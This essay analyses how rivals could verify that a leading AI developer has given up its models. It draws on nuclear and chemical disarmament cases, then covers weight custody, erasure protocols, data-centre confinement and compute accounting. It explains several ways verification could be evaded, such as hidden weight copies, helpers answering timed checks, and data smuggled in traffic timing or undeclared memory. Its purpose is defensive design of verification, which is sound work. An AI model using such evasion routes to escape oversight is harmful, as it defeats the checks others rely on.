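Analysts can calculate d when the search covers a finite list. If a state declares 100 sealed containers and has emptied five, an inspector who opens 37 at random has about a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one empty. Undeclared places have no list to sample from, so analysts have to estimate d by judging how many hiding places or production routes the search would have exposed. Even if inspectors visit every declared site, d is close to zero for anything kept elsewhere, so the destruction of Syria's declared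 chemicals should hardly have changed anyone's view of what Syria had left out of its declaration.

Past performance is a useful check on such judgements. UNSCOM worked in Iraq for four years before Iraq admitted to its biological programme, and it obtained that admission largely by using foreign suppliers' records. UNMOVIC never learned of the dumping near the palace. Blix knew that Iraqi scientists might not speak freely at home and planned to ask for interviews abroad, but the war began before he could. A search that depends on frightened witnesses has a lower d than the number of site visits suggests. Taha talked after Saddam had fallen, and Syrian weapons experts have given the OPCW several rounds of interviews since Assad's government collapsed.

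The formula assumes that a search either finds something or comes back clean, but in Iraq inspectors were left with missing records. The value of that evidence depends on how often disarmed states have missing records too. Suppose that p is 20 per cent, and that a state hiding anthrax would have missing records 90 per cent of the time. If a disarmed state would have them only 10 per cent of the time, missing records raise the chance of concealment to 69 per cent. But if the disarmed state had destroyed its anthrax in secret, and would therefore have missing records 60 per cent of the time, the chance rises only to 27 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the error over Iraq, which was that few people in 2003 gave much weight to the possibility that it had destroyed its anthrax and was lying about how.

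Disbelieving an honest state also does harm, which appears in the rule for when to stand down as G, the gain that a rival forgoes. In Iraq, the harm was a war. This is a reason to keep searching when moderate doubt remains and time allows, as Blix asked to do, instead of treating the doubt as a finding.

In Syria the search is still at an early stage. If a last stock of agent lay at one of the 100 or so undeclared locations, each equally likely, visits to 20 of them would have had at most a 20 per cent chance of finding it. By the table, an observer who began with a 20 per cent belief that such a stock existed would still be at 17 per cent after those visits failed to find it. In practice inspectors went first to the places they most suspected, which raises d, but the stock could also be outside the hundred. On a visit to Damascus in October 2026, Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new director-general,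 said that the most urgent task was to assess the sites that posed the greatest risk of weapons spreading, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*.

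## Handing the capability to someone else's custody

Whatever Syria left out of its declaration, the chemicals it shipped abroad in 2014 were certainly gone, because other governments received them, could analyse them, and destroyed them. Inspectors in South Africa and Iraq instead had to assess old logbooks, handwritten lists and the memories of people who had carried out the destruction. A recipient that holds an item can weigh and test it, so it doesn't need to rely on the giver's word about that item.

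### From declaration to receipt

The giver first declares what it has. The receiver or an inspector measures it on the giver's territory and seals the containers, so that anyone who opens one on the way leaves a mark. When the shipment arrives, the receiver checks the seals and measures the contents again. Nuclear accountants call the gap between the two figures the shipper/receiver difference:

difference = amount the shipper recorded − amount the receiver measured

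Both measurements contain errors. If each side can weigh and analyse 600 kilograms of HEU to within 0.5 per cent, each has an error of 3 kilograms. If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 4.2 kilograms, or 8.5 kilograms at two standard deviations. That is about a third of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as one bomb's worth. The comparable error for the waste at South Africa's enrichment plant was 526 kilograms. If the material is mixed and dirty and each side's error is 2 per cent, the combined error at two standard deviations rises to 34 kilograms, which is more than a bomb's worth.

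In Project Sapphire, the United States carried out most of these steps at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan, which still had HEU from a Soviet submarine programme. The declaration was a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos", which the plant's director sent to an American diplomat in December 1993, according to *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022). Staff had recorded the quantities by hand in books, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*. In March 1994 an engineer from Oak Ridge, the American nuclear site in Tennessee, took samples at the plant. *Analysis of HEU Samples from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant* (Gift, 1994) reports his laboratory's results.

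Thirty-one Americans arrived that October with their own packing equipment. The *Project Sapphire After Action Report* lists about 2,200 kilograms of metal chunks, oxide pellets, uranium-beryllium fuel rods, contaminated graphite and process residues, in 1,032 containers of various shapes. Working twelve hours a day, six days a week, the team repacked everything into 448 shipping drums, and two cargo planes flew them to the United States on 20 and 21 November. One plant employee repeatedly gave the team false information, but this mattered less than it would have in an audit because the Americans handled every container themselves.

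They did less well at measuring the material again on arrival. Oak Ridge planned to run about 850 tests on 130 of the roughly 1,300 cans inside the drums. Andrews (1995), in *Staff Observations*, a memorandum for the federal board that oversees safety at such sites, found that nobody had run them before the last of the material went to a company in Virginia in October 1995. The tests were meant to identify hazards such as fire and toxic beryllium, not to check whether Kazakhstan had lied. Still, their absence left the receiver relying largely on its team's measurements at Ulba.

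The published totals also disagree. The after-action report gives roughly 600 kilograms of U-235, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives 581 kilograms of HEU, which at 90 per cent would contain about 523 kilograms of U-235. The 77-kilogram difference would be enough for three bombs. It probably arose because someone wrote "U-235" for "uranium", but a treaty would have to specify which it meant. A Russian official claimed at the time that the shipment could have held only 194.4 kilograms. The American and Kazakh accounts contradicted him, and the Americans could check because they had the uranium. The material was to be stored at Oak Ridge under IAEA safeguards, so other governments would not have had to rely on the Americans alone.

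### What a receipt leaves out

According to William Potter's 1995 account in *Transitions*, the team removed more HEU than Kazakhstan had declared. The surplus was welcome, but it means the plant's books were wrong, and a team relying on them could have missed a shortage just as easily. A receipt records how much material arrived, which doesn't establish how much existed.

After the airlift, Kazakhstan still had 2,900 kilograms of ordinary unused reactor fuel at Aktau on the Caspian Sea. The fuel was enriched to 26 per cent, which makes it HEU, and it contained about 750 kilograms of U-235, more than the whole Sapphire shipment. American defence officials had said after the airlift that they believed all the HEU left over from the Soviet Union was gone from Kazakhstan, but they may have meant only weapon-grade material. In 2001, Kazakhstan and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation,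 began a project to move the Aktau fuel to Ulba and dilute it under IAEA safeguards.

The other large removals also left something behind:

| Case | What left | Receiver | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, 1994 | About 600 kg of HEU | United States | 2,900 kg of 26 per cent fuel |
| Ukraine, to 1996 | About 1,900 strategic warheads, after smaller battlefield weapons in 1992 | Russia | Some HEU at research institutes, until 2012 |
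| Libya, 2004 | 25 tonnes of nuclear and missile documents and equipment in January; over 1,000 more parts in March | United States | Chemical weapons, some of them undeclared |
| Syria, 2014 | About 1,300 tonnes of chemicals | Several countries | Undeclared munitions and sites |
| Iran, 2015 | Over 11,000 kg of low-enriched uranium material | Russia | Up to 300 kg, and the enrichment plants |

Libya showed that a country can be open about one weapons programme while hiding part of another. It let American and British experts into secret sites and named its centrifuge suppliers, so investigators could compare its account with the suppliers'. But in 2011, after rebels had overthrown Muammar Gaddafi, the new government declared mustard-gas shells that he had hidden from the OPCW.

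A receiver can more easily check that everything has been handed over when it has its own list. Russia had inherited the Soviet military's records of the warheads in Ukraine, so it could notice if one failed to arrive. The suppliers of Iraq's reactor fuel could likewise notice if any fuel was missing. A government that receives something the giver made in secret has no such list.

The 2015 nuclear agreement allowed Iran to keep 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, so the important figure was the amount that stayed in the country. After a ship carrying uranium left for Russia on 28 December, the American secretary of state, John Kerry, called the shipment a significant step. *Iran ships uranium to Russia under nuclear deal* reports that the State Department still waited for the IAEA to rule on whether Iran was below the limit. Russia could confirm the delivery but not the amount left in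 Iran, which only inspectors there could measure.

### Keeping the material at home

South Africa never had to send its HEU abroad. It stored hundreds of kilograms under ordinary IAEA safeguards. Kelley attributes this to trust, which was high for South Africa and low for Libya. In Libya, the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the compound fed into centrifuges. Any state that complies with its safeguards agreement may hold weapon-grade uranium, and the IAEA does not decide which states deserve trust. Libya gave up its material because other governments pressed it to.

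Inspectors who visit a storage site can find that something is missing, but they cannot stop the government that owns the site from taking it or locking them out. Custody abroad does not depend on the continued consent of the government that gave up the capability, and Iran has shown how much that can matter.

The 2015 shipment included all of Iran's uranium enriched to 20 per cent, except what had already been made into fuel plates (RFE/RL, *U.S. Says Uranium Transferred From Iran To Russia*). Kerry said the shipment had tripled the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb, from two or three months to between six and nine. But Iran kept several thousand centrifuges, and the transfer was formally a swap for natural uranium (Sanger and Kramer, 2015, *Iran Hands Over Stockpile of Enriched Uranium to Russia*). The United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, and Iran began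 to exceed its limits in 2019. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 265 kilograms of U-235, which would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

Until then, IAEA inspectors had been in Iranian facilities almost daily and could report the size of the stock to a tenth of a kilogram. Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants that month, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. In a report of 13 November 2026, described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), the agency said it still could not verify the location or condition of the 60 per cent uranium, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. It said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material.

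Iran had let inspectors visit its Bushehr power station twice in the previous three months, but none of the bombed sites. Inspectors had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, and the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had said in June that there was a "widespread impression" that the stock was still near that plant, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, but an impression is much weaker evidence than a weighed and sealed container.

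Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published a Persian version of the report, pointed out that the IAEA's inability to verify the stock does not prove that Iran diverted it. Iraq was in the same position over its anthrax. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war that began in February 2026 had permanently ended, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper. If the 60 per cent uranium had been held outside Iran, for example in Russia, neither the bombing nor the dispute over access would have affected anyone's count of it.

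### Finding a custodian

Few governments want to store another country's dangerous materials. When the UN tried to remove Iraq's HEU, environmental groups in France and Russia objected to importing what they called nuclear waste, Kelley writes. In November 2013, after street protests, Albania refused to let the OPCW destroy Syria's chemicals on its territory. The United States eventually neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals aboard a ship, the *Cape Ray*, in the Mediterranean.

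Some American officials would have preferred Russia to take the Kazakh uranium, but Moscow was not interested. "We produce enough of it ourselves," an official of its nuclear ministry said afterwards, in Time's *Arms Control*. Washington also considered leaving the uranium at Ulba and paying for better guards. It rejected this because of the cost and because, as a Pentagon official told Tirpak (1995) in *Project Sapphire*, the material's security would always be somewhat uncertain.

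Kazakhstan did not want the uranium either, so the price was modest, though nobody published it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites outside estimates of 10 to 20 million dollars in cash and goods, far below the 100 million that a Pentagon source gave Time. The goods included 102 computers, eight pursuit vehicles and medical supplies. A leader giving up a decisive capability would expect much more. It would also easily find takers, but whichever state accepted a working capability would become the new leader.

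### What Ukraine was promised

Ukraine gave up its nuclear warheads by sending them to Russia, the country it had most reason to fear. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian territory, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In March 1992 Ukraine stopped sending battlefield weapons to Russia because it had no proof that Russia was dismantling them, and it resumed only after Russia agreed to let Ukrainian observers watch the dismantling.

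In January 1994 the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed that the strategic warheads would also go to Russia for dismantling. Ukraine would receive American aid, and fuel for its power reactors in return for the uranium in the warheads. On 5 December, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They also promised to seek action from the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, but none of them promised to defend it. The last warheads left by June 1996.

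Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine asked for the consultations provided for in the memorandum, but Russia did not attend. In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country. The Security Council could do little because Russia has a veto. The United States and Britain supplied weapons and money but did not send troops to fight.

Whether the warheads would have prevented this is disputed. Ukraine could not launch them in 1994, and it would have needed years to replace the control systems and learn to maintain the weapons, probably under sanctions. A leader that already controls its capability has more to lose than Ukraine did. But the exchange was uneven in a way that applies to any leader, because Russia could break its promises at any time and Ukraine could not take back its warheads.

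Libya had a smaller version of the same problem. In 2009 Gaddafi, who thought the West had given him too little, held up the last shipment of enriched uranium, which was almost the only leverage he had left. In 2011 he unsuccessfully cited his disarmament as an argument against NATO's air campaign.

A custodian could agree to return the capability if the other side broke the deal. This would give the leader some insurance, but rivals would have to worry that the leader might provoke a breach, or claim one, to get the capability back. Kazakhstan's uranium raised no such worry once the Americans had diluted it into reactor fuel.

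### Chips and files

AI chips can go through the same steps as uranium. If a developer ships 100,000 chips to a custodian, it has 100,000 fewer, and the custodian can count them, read their serial numbers and run them. Finding out whether the developer had others would take a wider count of chips. The developer could still use the shipped chips over a network, even from another continent, so the custodian would have to control their power and network connections as well as the building.

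Model weights are different because sending a file means copying it. Suppose a leader declares its best model and sends the weights to an international body. The leader could first publish a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file that changes if any number in it changes. The custodian would calculate the hash of the file it received and check that the two matched. It could then run the model and compare its performance with results outsiders recorded when the model was on sale. If both checks passed, the custodian would have excellent evidence that it had the real model.

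It would have no evidence that it had the only one:

uranium the giver still has = what it had − what it sent

copies of the file the giver still has = what it had

A leader would always pass these tests, whether or not it had secretly kept a copy. In the terms used for searches in Iraq and Syria, the chance d of catching a hidden copy is zero, so the tests should not change a rival's estimate of whether a copy remains. Sending the physical drives would help only if the weights had been confined since training to hardware that could not release them, and outsiders had been able to verify that all along. Otherwise, someone could have read the drives first, and the leader would still have to prove that it had deleted its own copies.

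Handing over weights also creates risks that handing over uranium does not. After the transfer, two parties can run the model instead of one, and thieves have another place to steal it from. The custodian could reduce these risks by encrypting the file and dividing the key among several governments, so that none could open it alone. This would protect the custodian's copy but would do nothing about any copy the leader had kept.

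A deposited copy could still help inspectors. If they later suspected that the leader was running the supposedly deleted model, they could compare the suspect system's answers with the copy's. South Africa's inspectors lost the chance to make such comparisons when they burned the bomb records in the desert. The copy would also give the leader the insurance that Ukraine lacked, because the custodian could send it back in hours. Rivals would have to decide whether a leader that could recover its model so quickly had given it up.

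## Proving that model weights have been deleted

A leader has to delete its own copies of its model whether or not it deposits one with a custodian. Each copy is a small file. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter. That fits on a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum, and a 400-gigabit-per-second data-centre link can carry it in 20 seconds. One server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has enough fast memory to run it.

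An inspector who has one such drive can confirm with near certainty that it no longer holds the model. Researchers first developed the method for much smaller devices.

### Filling the memory with something else

Nobody can look into a device and see that a file is missing, but a checker can make sure that the device is full of something else. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed this in 2010 for cheap wireless sensors that might be carrying malicious software. Their efficient version of the proof has four steps:

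1. The checker generates random data as large as the device's entire writable memory and sends it.
2. The device writes this data over whatever was there before.
3. The device calculates a short code from the data, using the last 128 or more bits as a key, and returns the code.
4. The checker does the same calculation and compares the two codes.

The verifier has to send the key last, so that the device cannot start the calculation until all the data has arrived and must store all of it. If the device only had to return an ordinary hash, dishonest software could update the hash as each piece of data arrived and never store the data. The device also cannot compress the data, because it is random. If the code is right, the device had no space left for an old file. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and the fastest version of the calculation took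 another 28.

The proof assumes that the checker knows exactly how much memory the device has and that nobody has altered the hardware. Perito and Tsudik remark that no purely software-based check can succeed against altered hardware. A small program that carries out the steps must sit in memory that nobody can rewrite. The device must also communicate only with the checker during the test, because a helper with spare memory could hold the random data and calculate the code for the device. For a sensor with one radio, Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the signal.

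*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues, 2024) replaces this last assumption with a time limit on replies. After the device has filled its memory, the checker asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations, one after another, and times each reply. A distant helper cannot answer in time because its message has too far to travel. The method excludes a helper in another city much more easily than one in the next room. If the checker allows one millisecond for a reply, light in a glass fibre can travel to a helper about 100 kilometres away and back.

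*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports tests of seven protocols on three small devices, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory, and finds them practical, although slow devices took several seconds. It notes that the protocols are meant to clear out malicious software, not to stop a laboratory from recovering the old data from the hardware. A company cleaning its own sensors has no reason to attempt such a recovery, but a leader that secretly wanted its model back would, and a rival would need to rule that out.

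The guarantees are also looser than a rival would want. One of the methods provably erases only a thirty-second of the memory. Another, run with 71 timed questions on 8 kilobytes, guarantees that at least 90 per cent has been erased, with at most a one in a thousand chance that a cheat passes. The unproven tenth is harmless at that size, but on a server with 15 terabytes of storage it would be 1.5 terabytes, which is more than the whole model. More questions would shrink the unproven share but make the test longer.

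### Wiping an AI server

The largest device in those tests had less than a two-millionth of the storage that the model needs. *Memory Wipes* describes the engineering company Amodo Design's first attempts to do the same on AI hardware. Sending enough random data to fill a rack of servers, about 500 terabytes, would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. Amodo instead used the method of Bursuc and colleagues, in which the checker sends only a short random seed. The server generates the data from the seed, with each value depending on earlier ones, and writes it into its memory.

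This creates a new way to cheat, because the server could leave some places empty and calculate their contents when the checker asked. To prevent this, the company's engineers arranged the filling so that recreating any missing value took at least 65,536 steps. The processor could do only about 40,900 in the one millisecond allowed for a reply.

| Test or estimate | Storage | Time |
|---|---|---|
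| Perito and Tsudik, sensor | 644 kilobytes | About 1.5 minutes |
| Amodo Design, one drive, writing only | 1 terabyte | About 1 hour 35 minutes |
| Amodo Design, estimate for one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system | Working memory only | About 43 minutes |
| Amodo Design, estimate for a GB200 system with its drives | 15 terabytes of drives | Over 24 hours |

Writing to the drives takes most of the time. The company's test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over the full terabyte. Writing to several drives at once might cut the time from a day to a few hours. The server estimates are scaled up from smaller tests, and the company corrected them after its first version left out part of the security requirement. Nobody has yet shown the whole procedure working on a full rack.

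A leader that was giving up its capability for good could tolerate a day's delay. Inspectors would also have to wipe everything at once, which is harder. If they wiped one drive and then the next, someone could move the file from the second to the first in between, and the same is true of neighbouring servers. A developer with ten data centres would have to take all ten out of service together, or keep each one disconnected until the last had been wiped. Network switches have memory too, and the company has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

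Inspectors do not need to read back every byte. If a server has failed to store a share *s* of the filling and the checker examines *t* random places, then

chance of catching the gap = 1 − (1 − s)^t

Perito and Tsudik state that if 1 per cent is missing and the checker examines 512 places, the chance of detection is 99.94 per cent. Their formula gives about 99.4 per cent, so the chance of missing the gap is roughly ten times what their figure implies. A one-terabyte model hidden in a 500-terabyte rack would take up 0.2 per cent of the space, and 512 checks would find it 64 per cent of the time. About 2,300 checks would raise that to 99 per cent, still a small number for a computer.

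Memory that inspectors do not know about is a bigger problem than sampling. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates memory wipes as "maybe impractical" because inspectors would have to erase more than 99.99 per cent of a rack's memory to be sure of removing saved models. They may not know enough about the developer's hardware and built-in software to do that. On a 500-terabyte rack, the remaining 0.01 per cent is 50 gigabytes, too little for a trillion-parameter model but enough for a much smaller one. Amodo Design expects to leave less than about one gigabyte unwiped, but this is compatible with the paper's estimate because the company's figure covers the memory it knows about. The obvious way to check for more memory would be to open up and examine some of the developer's machines.

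### Shredding the drives

Inspectors who doubt the wipe can destroy the hardware. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the usual reference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised in 2025, describes three levels of treatment. Clearing overwrites the storage that an ordinary user can reach. Purging makes the data unrecoverable even by a well-equipped laboratory but may leave the drive usable. Destroying does the same and ruins the drive.

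NIST wrote its guidance on erasing drives for organisations that want their own data gone, so a signed record of what staff did to each drive is usually enough. A rival would want its inspectors to check each serial number against the declaration and watch the shredding. The inspectors would first need to establish what was on each drive, for example by calculating a hash of its contents and comparing it with the one the leader had published. If they shredded the drives unread, they would know only that some drives had been destroyed, and nobody could re-examine the contents later, just as nobody can re-examine the records that South Africa burned.

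One of NIST's purging methods seems well suited to large files because it takes seconds. If a drive has only ever held encrypted data, its owner can destroy the key and leave the data in place. But the owner would then have to prove that no copy of the key survived, and a key is usually 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a scrap of paper.

### Copies on other devices

A proof of erasure can show at most that a particular device held only random data at a particular time. The owner could reload the model a minute later from a copy stored elsewhere. Such copies usually exist, because developers save versions of a model throughout training, make backups, and put the finished weights on every group of servers that answers users. To extend the proof to every device, inspectors would need a complete list of devices and models, including any that outsiders have never heard of.

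Searching for the file by its hash would not prove deletion, because a developer may have many versions of a model with slightly different weights that perform equally well. If inspectors found no match on a drive, they would have ruled out only the declared version.

Deletion is hard to prove because copying an ordinary file leaves no trace on the original. Information in quantum states behaves differently, and in 2020 Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this to design a form of encryption that lets recipients prove they have deleted a message.

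The scheme can be illustrated with photons, the particles of light. A sender can encode a 0 or a 1 by polarising a photon either vertically or horizontally, or along one of two diagonals. Measuring a diagonally encoded photon the first way, or the reverse, gives a random result and destroys the encoded bit. The sender encrypts the message using bits encoded the first way and mixes in test photons encoded diagonally, without revealing which are which. To delete the message, the recipient measures every photon diagonally and reports the results, which the sender compares with the test photons. A recipient that had tried to read the message by measuring the first way would have a one in two chance of matching each test photon, and so about a one in a million chance of matching 20. Once the sender has accepted the report, the recipient cannot recover the message even if it later gets the key.

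Quantum certified deletion cannot prove that model weights have been deleted. Nobody can store a terabyte in quantum states, and even if someone could, the chips that run a model need its weights as ordinary numbers in memory, where anyone with access can copy them. The scheme also can prove deletion only by the recipient of a message. A leader that trained a model is like the sender, who keeps the original.

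### Orders, oaths and insiders

Without a technical proof of deletion, others would have to rely on people. A court or regulator could order a company to delete a model and require its executives to swear that they had done so. The oath would not prove that every copy was gone, but it would give the executives a reason to make sure that their staff had complied, and anyone who lied could be prosecuted. It would be less useful to a foreign government than to the leader's own, because the foreign government may suspect that the leader's government wants the company to keep a copy.

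An order given in good faith can also fail. President Nixon ordered the destruction of a physical stock of toxins that few people could reach, yet the Central Intelligence Agency kept its shellfish toxin. An engineer who routinely makes backups could accidentally defeat an order to delete model weights.

Some developers also have a policy of keeping old models. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company existed. One reason it gave was that deleting old models is a loss to researchers who want to study them. A company with such an archive would have to break a public promise to relinquish its models, though the archive would at least give inspectors a place to start.

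Insiders are the likeliest source of evidence that a copy survives. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and note that both have strong precedents. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much they could add. Suppose that ten people know about a hidden copy, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is

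1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 per cent

That is the value of d, the chance that a search would find the copy if it existed, in the formula from the Iraqi and Syrian cases. A rival that began with a 20 per cent suspicion, and heard nothing for a year, would be left with

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18 per cent

After five years without a whistleblower, the rival's suspicion that the leader kept a copy would be about 13 per cent, and it would take about 32 years to fall to 1 per cent. These numbers are invented. Better rewards and protection for whistleblowers could make a report in any given year much more likely, but a smaller group of insiders would make one less likely, and a single person can copy a terabyte of weights. Over those decades other developers would overtake a hidden model and it would lose much of its value, so the rival's safety would come more from the model becoming outdated than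 from the lack of reports.

### Keeping the weights in one building from the start

The best reply to these objections is that the weights may never have been copied elsewhere. If a developer created a model inside one monitored building and the weights never left, wiping every device there would delete every copy. Proofs of erasure and shredders would then be enough, because inspectors would know every place to check.

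Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, suggest a similar approach to monitoring every running copy of a model. Strong security would prevent the weights from leaving a data centre, and inspectors would watch that data centre closely. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their work calls this difficult but perhaps achievable if developers can protect the weights from theft in a small number of places. If a leader claimed to have given up its model, the security would also have to stop the leader itself from keeping a secret copy, even though it would own the building, employ the guards and know how the locks worked.

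The monitors would therefore have to belong to someone else and cover every route out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every data cable between a group of AI computers and the outside world. The taps hash everything that passes. An auditor can later pick some of the traffic and demand the original data, which goes to a separate facility that checks it against the hashes without exposing it to the auditor. If someone has altered the data since, the hashes will not match.

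Checking the data afterwards would not catch messages hidden in the signals' timing, in their electrical or optical properties, or in each packet's addressing information. The design therefore includes a gateway that removes such messages before the traffic leaves. It needs no processor that both sides trust, which matters because each side would suspect chips made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a related design that would keep the developer's confidential data, even in encrypted form, inside the monitored facility. That would make it easier for a company to agree.

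How well this could work depends on how much data the building has to send out. If it serves a million people at once and sends each of them 100 characters a second, its ordinary traffic is 100 megabytes a second, which equals the size of the whole model every 2.8 hours. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that inspectors could recompute a sample of a data centre's outputs to confirm that the model really produced them, but finds it unclear whether this could keep hidden messages below 1 per cent of the traffic. In this example, 1 per cent would be enough to carry out the whole model in 12 days.

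Limiting the traffic helps more. According to the same post, governments could restrict connections to 100 kilobits a second with a year's preparation. One connection at that speed would need two and a half years to carry a terabyte, but a thousand would need less than a day, so the limit would have to apply to the building's total traffic. A limit that strict would rule out serving the model to the public, so confinement suits a model that the developer has never released. However, outsiders would have no earlier record of such a model's performance to compare with the file that inspectors are shown.

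People and equipment leaving the building would also need to be checked, because anyone could be carrying a drive and every broken server sent for repair contains memory. Harack and colleagues base their proposals on chips because it is easier to place verifiable controls on a physical asset than on data or algorithms. Confinement tries to make a file easier to control in the same way, by keeping it inside one building, so it needs the searches and seals used at a nuclear store as well as network monitoring.

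Monitoring has to begin before training does. Otherwise someone could take out a half-trained model before inspectors arrived, and finishing it elsewhere would take much less work than starting again. With monitoring from the start, d would be the chance that the monitors would have caught anyone taking out a copy. If that chance were 95 per cent and they caught nothing, a rival's suspicion that a copy existed would fall from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent, which may be good enough to act on. No inspection of a finished model could do as well. But Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods in their report, including stronger protection for model weights, needed years of research and development, and the taps and wipes are still at the stage of designs and early tests.

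For models that already exist, the monitoring would come too late. Their weights have been on many servers, sometimes in several companies' data centres, and the developer may not have a full record of who copied them. Moving the known copies into a monitored building would make new copies harder to take, but any copy taken earlier would still be outside, so the rival's suspicion should hardly change. A developer that has published a model's weights for anyone to download, as some have, could not give that model up.

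Confinement could still be worth starting now for the next generation of models, since older models matter less as newer ones overtake them. A leader would have to accept foreign monitors years before it had decided to give up its lead. South Africa faced a similar choice about whether to admit to its bombs while it still had them, and refused. A leader might also have secretly kept an older model, which it could use to help train a new one outside the building if it had enough chips that inspectors did not know about.

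## Reconstructing what an AI developer has trained

A leader could delete every declared model and still have one it never declared. Inspectors cannot search for a file they only suspect exists, but training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, so they could investigate what the leader's chips had been doing. Inspectors in South Africa did something similar when they worked out how much uranium the enrichment plant could have made and compared that with the declared amount.

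### The chip-hour account

One chip working for one hour is a chip-hour. The account is a subtraction:

room for undeclared models = chip-hours available − chip-hours explained by declared work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this compute accounting. They prefer to count the use of chips rather than electricity, which has many other uses, or algorithms, which take up almost no space. In the data centres they know about, inspectors must check that the developer did the work it declared and that this work fills nearly all of the chips' time. Chips that inspectors do not know about would add to the first term, so the result also depends on an accurate count of the leader's chips.

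Suppose a leader ran 200,000 chips for two years, or 3.5 billion chip-hours, and that declared work explains 95 per cent of them. The other 175 million chip-hours are equivalent to 10,000 chips running for the whole two years. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training runs well below top speed, and at an assumed 30 per cent the gap would allow:

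200,000 chips × 63 million seconds × 5% × 10¹⁵ × 30% ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations

The United States for a time required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). The gap leaves room for almost two models of that size. The table shows how much room a smaller gap would leave, measured against OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model that took 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train and is small by 2026 standards.

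| Unexplained share | Chip-hours | Operations | Models the size of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 175 million | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 600 |
| 2% | 70 million | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 240 |
| 1% | 35 million | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 120 |
| 0.1% | 3.5 million | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 12 |

A 5 per cent gap would still be too small to hide an undeclared model that took 10²⁷ operations, which is useful if the capability the leader is giving up needed that much, but it could hide smaller ones. The check also gets weaker over time, because the same percentage of a larger fleet can hide more training, and better methods let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer operations.

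Even an honest developer would be unable to account for all of its computing capacity, because chips sit idle, jobs crash, and researchers run experiments that nobody writes up. In South Africa, the missing U-235 was probably in the waste, where someone could have measured it later. Idle time on a chip leaves no physical trace, so if the developer didn't record it at the time, inspectors have nothing to measure.

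The declared work is also hard to convert into chip-hours. A declared model that took 10²⁷ operations would account for 926 million chip-hours if the chips averaged 30 per cent of top speed, but only 794 million if they averaged 35 per cent. The difference of 132 million is three-quarters of the gap in the example. If inspectors accept the lower speed when the true one was higher, they will fail to notice that much missing chip time. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable speed for a given job as an unsolved research problem.

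### Logs that the developer cannot rewrite

Shavit designed a system that would collect the evidence while training is under way. It relies on firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, and works as follows:

1. At random moments the firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights that it holds in memory. The developer stores the copy.
2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy. It either saves the hash in memory that only it can write to or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
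3. Inspectors later choose chips at random. They check each serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching weights and a training transcript, which is a record of the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, the random starting point and the versions of the weights saved along the way.
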